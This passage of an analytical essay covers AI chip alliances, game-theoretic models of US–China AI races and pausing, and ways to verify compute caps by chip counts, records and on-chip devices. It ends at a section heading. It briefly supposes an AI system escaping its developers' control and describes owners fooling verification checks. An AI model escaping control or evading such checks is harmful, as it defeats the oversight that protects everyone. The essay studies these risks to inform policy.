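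The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Varghese reports in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* that one aim is to reduce "coercive dependencies" and single points of failure. China builds its own chips for the same reason. Each side wants to become harder to threaten while keeping the other dependent on it.

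The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 21 members in June, counting the European Union as one. The list included the Philippines, which still had not signed in November. According to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), the country's Board of Investments expected it to join by the end of the year. The country's planned 4,000-acre industrial centre faces opposition because it could damage the environment and displace farmers and fishers.

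A minister from the United Arab Emirates said that joining Pax Silica would speed up American approval of his country's investments and give it access to technology that many others lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). In August the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among its partners, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

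Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reports that on 15 November ten members signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. They were the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, were not among them, so the United States would need support from beyond this group to control the whole chip supply chain. The declaration does not name China, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to countries "forming exclusive groupings", according to Tseng's *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (2026).

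China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, and describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation on AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. The offer was to developing countries in general, so it doesn't show what a government gains by joining. The organisation's network effects will probably be weak unless members also adopt common standards or technology.

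These groupings do not yet divide the world neatly in two. Kazakhstan is on The National's list of Pax Silica members and is also a founder of the Chinese-led organisation. One day after Singapore signed the November declaration, the United States required licences for chip shipments to the country. Governments can still benefit from both sides, and the United States does not necessarily trust those that join its coalition.

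However, chokepoints could make the division stable. In the earlier example of ten states and a common standard, an even split left every state worse off than having no standard, but any state could gain 2 by moving to the other group. If moving also meant losing chips or models worth 3, no state would move, and the harmful split would persist.

### Chokepoints as a means of enforcement

A government can use the same control to make others keep an agreement. As Farrell and Newman note, the United States has used its position in global networks against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly relies on control over chips. Governments could refuse chips to a data centre that broke the rules, and the chips might help inspectors check compliance.

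The November rule already contains some of the measures a treaty would need, including a computing threshold, licences and checks on customers. But it limits only Chinese and other restricted companies, and its aim is to preserve an American lead. Its threshold also does not match the draft treaty's cap on training. At the speeds implied by the treaty's figures, 750 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days, so a developer could stay within the American threshold and still train a model as large as the treaty allows.

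American control over chips could not enforce a treaty against the United States itself. China's hold on rare earths might help by giving Beijing a way to punish an American violation. The 2025 truce suggests that threats on both sides can produce restraint. But rare earths are poorly suited to this purpose, because a cut in supply would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers sooner than it would stop a data centre already running.

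The threatened state must also believe that keeping the agreement will protect it. In 2018 the United States left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and restored sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in America. European allies objected but could not easily avoid the American-centred financial system. A Chinese negotiator offered chips in exchange for inspections of Chinese data centres could reasonably ask what would stop the United States from later cutting off the chips anyway.

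### When leverage wears out

A country is more willing to depend on a supplier when it thinks a cut-off is unlikely. Suppose losing the supply would cost the country 10 and building a replacement would cost 4. It will build the replacement if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 40%. If the supplier threatens exclusion only for breaking a clear agreement, the country might put the chance at 20%, for an expected loss of 2. If the supplier also uses the threat in disputes over tariffs and market share, the country might put the chance at 60%, for an expected loss of 6. It would then spend the 4 on a replacement, and the supplier would permanently lose its leverage.

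The chip controls have probably taken China past this point. American officials have tightened them, relaxed them and tightened them again within a few years, so a Chinese company can't count on any supply lasting. China might still find an offer of chips in return for inspections attractive while its own chips are worse, but the offer would have to be more reliable than past American policy.

Whether chips provide enough leverage also depends on how long an agreement needs to last. If China is many years behind, as Bessent thinks, chips might help enforce the year or two of delay that Amodei wants. But the halt that Scher and colleagues propose could continue for decades, long enough for China to develop a full supply chain of its own. Chips could help persuade China to join such a treaty, but probably not to stay in it once it had that supply chain.

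## What formal race models say about when rivals slow down

Rivals would need less leverage over each other if each had its own reasons to slow down. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out when rivals would have such reasons. The games in the earlier tables started from fixed payoffs, but in these models the payoffs follow from assumptions about skill, hostility and danger. Anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see whether the race still happens. Because the inputs are illustrative, the models are better at showing how each factor affects a race than at predicting what the United States and China will do.

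### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building an AI that works and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms every team.

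A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, *m*, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *m* is small, teams have similar capabilities, and a careless team can easily overtake a better one.

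Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, and both choose the same safety level *s*. Each then has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*m*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the cut raises its expected payoff by *xse*/*m*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by *x* if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/2. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *se*/*m* = 1/2, or *s* = *m*/(2*e*). Safety can't exceed 1, so in equilibrium each team chooses 1 or *m*/(2*e*), whichever is smaller.

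With *m* = 1 and full enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Adding competitors brings the risk back, because a team that is less likely to win is also less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The number of teams replaces the 2 in the formula, so five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 60% risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

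In the model, knowledge about capability can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its low safety level.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the winner's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. To match the leader's score, the laggard would have to lower its safety level to *s* − *d*, and winning would then be worth *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard doesn't try to overtake as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if *d*/*e* is higher than 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader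 that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *m* = 2, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither capability** | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| **Only its own capability** | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| **Both capabilities** | 67% | 42% | 42% |

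The risk is lowest in every case when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rival's lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when *m* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, but raises it from 33% to 42% when *m* is 2 and enmity is full.

### When a pause serves both states

In a May 2026 paper that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues adapt this approach to two states that each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or pause work on it. The result depends on four quantities.

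The capability gap is the lead of the stronger state, the frontrunner, over the laggard. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states bear the cost of lost control, *C*, if the winner's AI escapes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than a bitter enemy's victory, but here *C* can be several times the value of winning.

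The last quantity is uncertainty. Even a small lead almost guarantees victory when uncertainty is low, but the laggard has a fair chance when it is high. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, although in their equations one of the two states always builds it.

In these models, racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk that the winner loses control, and pausing is assumed to carry none. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers. Among more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a comparable disaster. Those answers are about AI as a whole, so they don't show how much danger a state adds by racing instead of pausing.

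If two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1 both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%. If *C* is 1, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so it gains by racing. The table shows a state's expected payoff at three values of *C*.

| Cost of lost control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
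|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| **3** | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| **10** | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

If the cost is below about 1.6, these states do better by racing whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if its rival raced, because joining the race would add to a danger it fears more than defeat.

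A large capability gap can produce a fourth outcome, in which only the laggard races. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and *C* is 3. The frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both paused and 62% of the time if only the laggard raced. Against a racing laggard, the frontrunner expects a payoff of 0.45 by pausing and 0.30 by racing, so it pauses. With the frontrunner pausing, the laggard expects 0.12 by pausing and 0.15 by racing, so it races.

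An agreement would then mainly have to persuade the weaker state. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that the United States would give up more than China. The difference arises because a pause in this model preserves the frontrunner's lead, while Plan A would let China catch up.

Other models suggest that laggards may be easier to restrain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but if technological leadership is very valuable, it works only when the gap between the two is neither too small nor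 too large.

The thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model are sensitive to its assumptions. For equally capable states, the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable drops from 1.6 to 0.8 if *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, and by about as much if uncertainty doubles. It rises to 2.9 if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%. A government that doubted the 15% figure could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still race.

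The model's payoffs also fit slow, careful development better than the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which could last for decades. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a safe superintelligence. If nobody expected to collect the prize for decades, a mutual pause would be worth less than 0.5.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to expect greater harm from losing control of AI. They point to expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks the harm would outweigh the value of winning. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests he gives more weight to the winner's advantage.

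### Keeping pace with safety research

In both of these models, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms adjust their speed continuously, so each can respond to the other. They published the model in September, less than two weeks after Amodei called for companies to pace AI development.

Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows in proportion to its speed. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the rate at which such a disaster arrives is called the hazard. Pacing means developing at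 speed *g*, so that capability grows no faster than the safety threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate *a* when it races and shrink at rate *b* when its rival races, with *a* greater than *b*. Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold with profits of 1 a year and discount future profits at rate *r*. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*) a year, so they are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)). If both race, profits grow at the faster rate of *a* − *b*, but they could end at any time, with a constant hazard *h*. This has the same effect as adding *h* to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*).

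With *r* = 0.10, *a* − *b* = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 13.3. Racing is worth 16.7 at a hazard of 0.01, or roughly a 1% chance of disaster each year, but only 10 at a hazard of 0.05. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.025. This comparison shows which joint outcome the firms would prefer, but not whether they would pace, because neither firm can choose a joint outcome alone.

Fudenberg and Koh use a theorem to answer when rivals slow down. It covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. The example in the table uses *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 0.04.

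| Hazard | In the example | What firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)** | Below 0.025 | They can race, but cannot pace together indefinitely |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 0.025 to 0.045 | They can either race or pace |
| **Above (1 − *g*)*a*** | Above 0.045 | They can pace, but always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

At the lower cutoff, the two payoffs are equal. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)*a* of growth from its own development but regains (1 − *g*)*b* because its rival has slowed too. A firm that slows down alone regains nothing, so the upper cutoff depends only on *a*, and the hazard must be greater to make slowing worthwhile. Even then, slowing alone helps only a firm in the lead, because a rival that was level would push the frontier past the threshold anyway. Between the cutoffs, the firms' position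 is much like the trust dilemma.

When the firms follow the pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile. But pacing may never begin if capability is already far above the safety threshold. Waiting for safety research to catch up would then mean giving up too much growth while the danger continued, so the firms would keep racing. A plan to pace AI could therefore come too late even if every company agreed that the danger was real.

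Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.01 and 0.018, so a smaller hazard would be enough to sustain restraint. More money for safety research could therefore help without a treaty, although firms facing a hazard between the new cutoffs might still race if each expected the other to.

### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

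Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and is possible if it is above the upper cutoff, no matter how long cheating takes to discover. Between the cutoffs, whether pacing is possible depends on how soon firms can discover cheating.

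In the example, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about eight months at a hazard of 0.026, nearly four years at 0.03 and 17 years at 0.04. These aren't forecasts, but they show that secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely great enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators inside the company like those Amodei proposes. The benefit might be greater than they calculate, because they assume a hidden system causes no harm and brings no advantage before its release. A real system might escape during testing or speed up its developer's research.

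This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because the two models deal with different knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn who is ahead, then make one choice and cannot respond to each other afterwards. If they are almost level, each sees that being slightly less careful could win the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether their rival has sped up, and can speed up in reply. Fear of that reply can keep both from speeding up, but only if each expects the other to notice in time.

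Even knowing who is ahead is not always harmful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to Armstrong's model, so a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. The paper uses "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead improves the odds. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 65% chance of winning, and at 20 it has an 88% chance.

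Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart and take more risks when they learn they are close. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters a great deal, because cutting corners then gains little even in a close race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities if decisiveness is below about 6, and safer knowing only their own if it is higher.

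The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he didn't back up the claim. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

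A visible lead can push a rival to speed up, as it did in the space race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that it had a real lead. Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but he responded by speeding up the American programme, which put a satellite into orbit less than four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

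These cases show how the theory works, but they are weak tests of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race also fits the model imperfectly. Its danger came mainly from the missiles it produced, whereas the danger in the model comes from developing a technology carelessly.

Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Success was so uncertain that American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, which he and his colleagues had calculated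 was improbable.

If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and most dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can increase the risk.

Quick detection can also have a drawback. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops development can never restart. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed. If news travels faster, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, more transparency can therefore make an immediate joint stop impossible, and it becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough.

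The case for transparency is strongest once rivals have agreed on a limit, because each then needs to know whether the other is keeping it. News that a rival is close to a breakthrough is riskier, since it may tempt a state to break the limit itself. If the agreement caps capability, it is hard to check compliance without also revealing progress, because inspectors would have to measure how capable each side's systems were. Checking a cap on computing power would reveal less about those capabilities.

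### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state or firm as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also competes for re-election every four years, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Emery-Xu and colleagues let governments differ in how much they fear a disaster, and expect autocracies to fear it less. They find that a careful government becomes less careful when it races against a careless one.

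Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about profits, but they suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would presumably care about deaths as well as lost income, which would make pacing easier. But it might also value beating its rival much more than a firm would.

Most of the models also have only two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow more and usually find that additional players increase the danger, but none includes a coalition that states can join or leave. Most also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that safety falls, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. With full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, a state's safety level can fall by half if the loser's tests matter as much as the winner's.

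Roussel and colleagues leave to later work the question of what happens when states disagree about the danger. In the example of two equally capable states, if one rated the harm from losing control at 3 but knew that the other rated it at 1, both would race.

Network effects and trade ties are also missing, though they can be added. In the same example, if both states put the cost at 1, a trade loss of just over 0.07 for a state that races alone would turn the race into a trust dilemma.

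Closer ties don't always favour restraint. If trade spreads the benefits of AI in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's progress does less harm and *b* falls, say from 0.04 to 0.01. At a hazard of 0.03, this raises the value of pacing from 13.3 to 16.7 and the value of racing from 12.5 to 20, so both firms would now rather race. Each gains less when the other slows down, and both accept more danger in exchange for faster growth.

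## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Rivals find restraint easier to sustain when each would soon notice the other breaking it. A government could prove its compliance by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they liked, but governments rarely offer this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that one reason is a "transparency-security trade-off", in which inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain why states so seldom limit their arms, since enough inspection would remove that fear.

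### Two requirements for a deal

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state can respond with sanctions, an attack or weapons of its own. Each response uses resources or does damage, so both sides would be better off if the first state stayed unarmed and received something in return. Such a deal has a transparency requirement: the watching state must be likely enough to discover cheating that the first state does better by complying. It also has a security requirement: inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal.

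A simplified example shows how the requirements can conflict. State B gains 3 by arming unnoticed and loses 1 if State A catches it, so B no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of discovery reaches 75%. A's spies and satellites would catch B only 40% of the time, so A wants inspections. Without inspections, an attack would leave A 2 worse off than keeping the deal. Suppose that for every ten percentage points inspections add to the chance of discovery, A also learns enough to make an attack worth 0.5 more. A would then be tempted to attack only when the chance of discovery was above 80%, and any chance between 75% and 80% would support a deal. If every ten points made an attack worth 1 more, A would be tempted above 60%, and no level of inspection would meet both requirements.

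If A's own intelligence could already catch cheating 75% of the time, A wouldn't need inspections. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspections a closed deal and one with inspections an open deal.

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. If B stood to gain 99 from cheating instead of 3, the chance of discovery would have to reach 99%, but B could offer that by opening up further without becoming less secure. This bears on Aschenbrenner's warning that a party could suddenly break out of a treaty on superintelligence. In the model, a state that spots a breakout as it begins is no worse off than without a treaty, because it can respond in the same way. But this result holds only if inspections are almost perfect and reveal nothing else.

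### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three settings, including Iraq after the Gulf War, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Senior American officials took this as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them would also have learned how his guards protected him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security.

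Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because a factory that built airliners could soon build bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run low, and it feared that France would stop relying on British protection if the French saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

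During the Cold War, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any site connected with intermediate-range missiles at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. A deal became possible when American negotiators devised a sensor for a single Soviet factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

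These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off mattered in important cases, but this doesn't show how many other negotiations it ruined. The Soviet change of mind also suggests that the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it. A government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can say that inspections would expose its secrets.

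### Why some technologies are easier to control

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on the equipment's appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into a state's economy and armed forces. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who look closely will see other things too.

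| | Military use is easy to tell apart | Military use is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the technology itself puts few obstacles in the way | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections, but these reveal little else |
| **High integration** | Warships: states rely on intelligence or restrict inspections | Cyber weapons: states need intrusive inspections but can't afford what these would reveal |

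Scholars had no agreed list of military technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe made one. It includes every technology that states have used in the modern era as a weapon or a platform for carrying one, but leaves out components, supporting systems and manufacturing methods. They checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. The final list has 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some had changed over time.

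The researchers judged that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. They graded both the technologies and the results themselves, so this tally may overstate the support for the theory. The bottom-right cell, which they call the dead zone, contains five episodes. Of these, only the one on biological weapons produced an agreement, and that agreement has no means of verification.

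A technology's military and civilian uses can also become more or less separate over time. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from armed ones. By the 1980s armies and companies used them for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times. Missiles, by contrast, became more separate from civilian technology once the superpowers put them in silos, far from their space programmes' launch pads. Vaynman and Volpe think this separation made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, but Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better satellites. If the separation mattered, states can make a technology easier to control by changing where they put it.

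### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The software in a delivery drone may differ little from the software in an armed one, and inspectors would have to study its inner workings to tell them apart. In doing so, they would learn about other weapons and products that use the same methods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that agreements limit how states use AI instead of what AI they possess. This would avoid most inspections, but states could respond to a violation only after the damage, which would be too late if the violation produced an uncontrollable superintelligence. Their forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone also goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, as AI often does.

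Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think superintelligence belongs in the opposite cell. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, full of chips that outsiders could identify as AI chips. Since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, no army or industry depends on it. States could also train it in separate data centres from those that run military AI, so that inspecting one kind would reveal little about the other.

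How companies build and sell frontier models supports the claim about ordinary AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 was a commercial product, yet the US government restricted it on national security grounds, so an inspector could not have classed it as simply civilian or military.

The claim about superintelligence is weaker. A company would probably work towards it by building successively larger commercial models with much the same chips, staff and methods. An outsider could see that a data centre was exceptionally large, but not whether its owner was training a better office assistant or a system meant to surpass every human researcher. Daley (2026) also points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

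Under a cap on computing power, inspectors would have to judge the size of a training run instead of its purpose. If states also required separate buildings for the largest runs, superintelligence would resemble nuclear technology, which is hard to classify but sits in a few isolated plants. Separate buildings would be a burden for companies, which could no longer easily switch idle chips between training and serving customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the project would be harder to distinguish if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing power. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a cap on training would not cover.

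### The proposed checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that owners are using declared chips as they claim, and that nobody has a large collection of undeclared ones. This RAND working paper is based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews many of the same methods. The table shows how ready the methods were when these two reports appeared.

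| Check | What it could detect | What it might reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | Missing or unreported chips | A country's total computing power | Possible at once with access to sites |
| **Satellite images and power readings** | Very large data centres | Little that rivals cannot already see, unless the power readings are detailed | Works for finding large sites, but not for showing what they do |
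| **On-site inspection** | Chips leaving a site, or false declarations | The site's layout, weak points and other users | Possible at once with access to sites |
| **Records of training runs** | Computing time the owner cannot explain | Code, data and research methods | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| **Devices on or beside chips** | A chip's location or forbidden work | Anything from a rough location to a full record of activity | Mostly needs years of development |
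| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Secret sites and false records | Whatever the person knows | Possible now, but of uncertain value |

#### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could begin counting at the factory. They could then use cameras and repeat visits to confirm that the chips remain at their declared locations. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium in a similar way because obtaining these materials is the hardest step in making a bomb. Chips are harder to trace, however, because they don't emit radiation as nuclear material does. Owners have also already bought large numbers of chips that no inspector has counted.

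A chip count with a small error might be good enough to prevent military domination but not to enforce a low cap on training. Suppose factories had made a million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and inspectors found 98.5% of them. At the speeds implied by the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, the missing 15,000 could carry out the largest training run the treaty allows in about 18 hours. Plan A tolerates the same 1.5% gap because it is meant to prevent a decisive advantage, not a single training run.

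A concentrated chip supply makes inspection easier, but it may not last. Export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to admit inspectors. But the controls also encourage China to build more chip factories of its own, and a reliable count would have to include those factories.

#### Satellites and power supplies

A giant data centre and its power supply are easy to see by satellite. Katzke and Futerman note that such evidence exposes no new secrets, since rivals can already collect it. A limit on the largest sites could therefore be checked without exposing secrets, like the limits on battleships. But satellites can't show what the chips inside are doing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a training run that a state was trying to disguise. A state that had signed a ban might also hide its training by spreading it over many sites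 with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

#### Checking the records

A data centre could keep a register of everything its chips do. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s, or 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A run at the draft treaty's limit takes about 11,200 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm how the owner used 290,000 chip-days, the remaining 10,000 are too few for a forbidden run, but if they can confirm only 280,000, the remaining 20,000 are enough.

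Inspectors would check the declared entries by rerunning a random sample of the work and comparing the results. If 5% of the entries were false and rerunning a false entry always exposed it, 60 reruns would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But owners could design code and data to deceive the test, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The reruns also need a data centre that neither side can use to steal the other's methods, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

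#### Devices on or beside chips

A chip could reveal its rough location by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its answer with a secret digital key, but someone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer in the chip's place.

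Another idea is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry enough text to serve customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code, so this seems to be one of the best ways to ease the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets.

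More ambitious devices would check the work itself. A secure processor beside a chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Both would sit in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues think separate devices may have advantages because both sides could vet them and owners could add them to chips that aren't secure. Security features inside a chip might reveal more, but China would have to trust an American supplier not to have hidden anything in them.

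If an agreement limited models' capabilities instead of computing power, inspectors would have to test the models. Secure hardware could run a test that both sides had approved without revealing the model to the tester or the test data to the model's owner. Inspectors would also need proof that the tested model was the one the company had trained or deployed. A low score on an agreed test would not prove that a model was safe, because the science of such tests is still young.

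#### Whistleblowers

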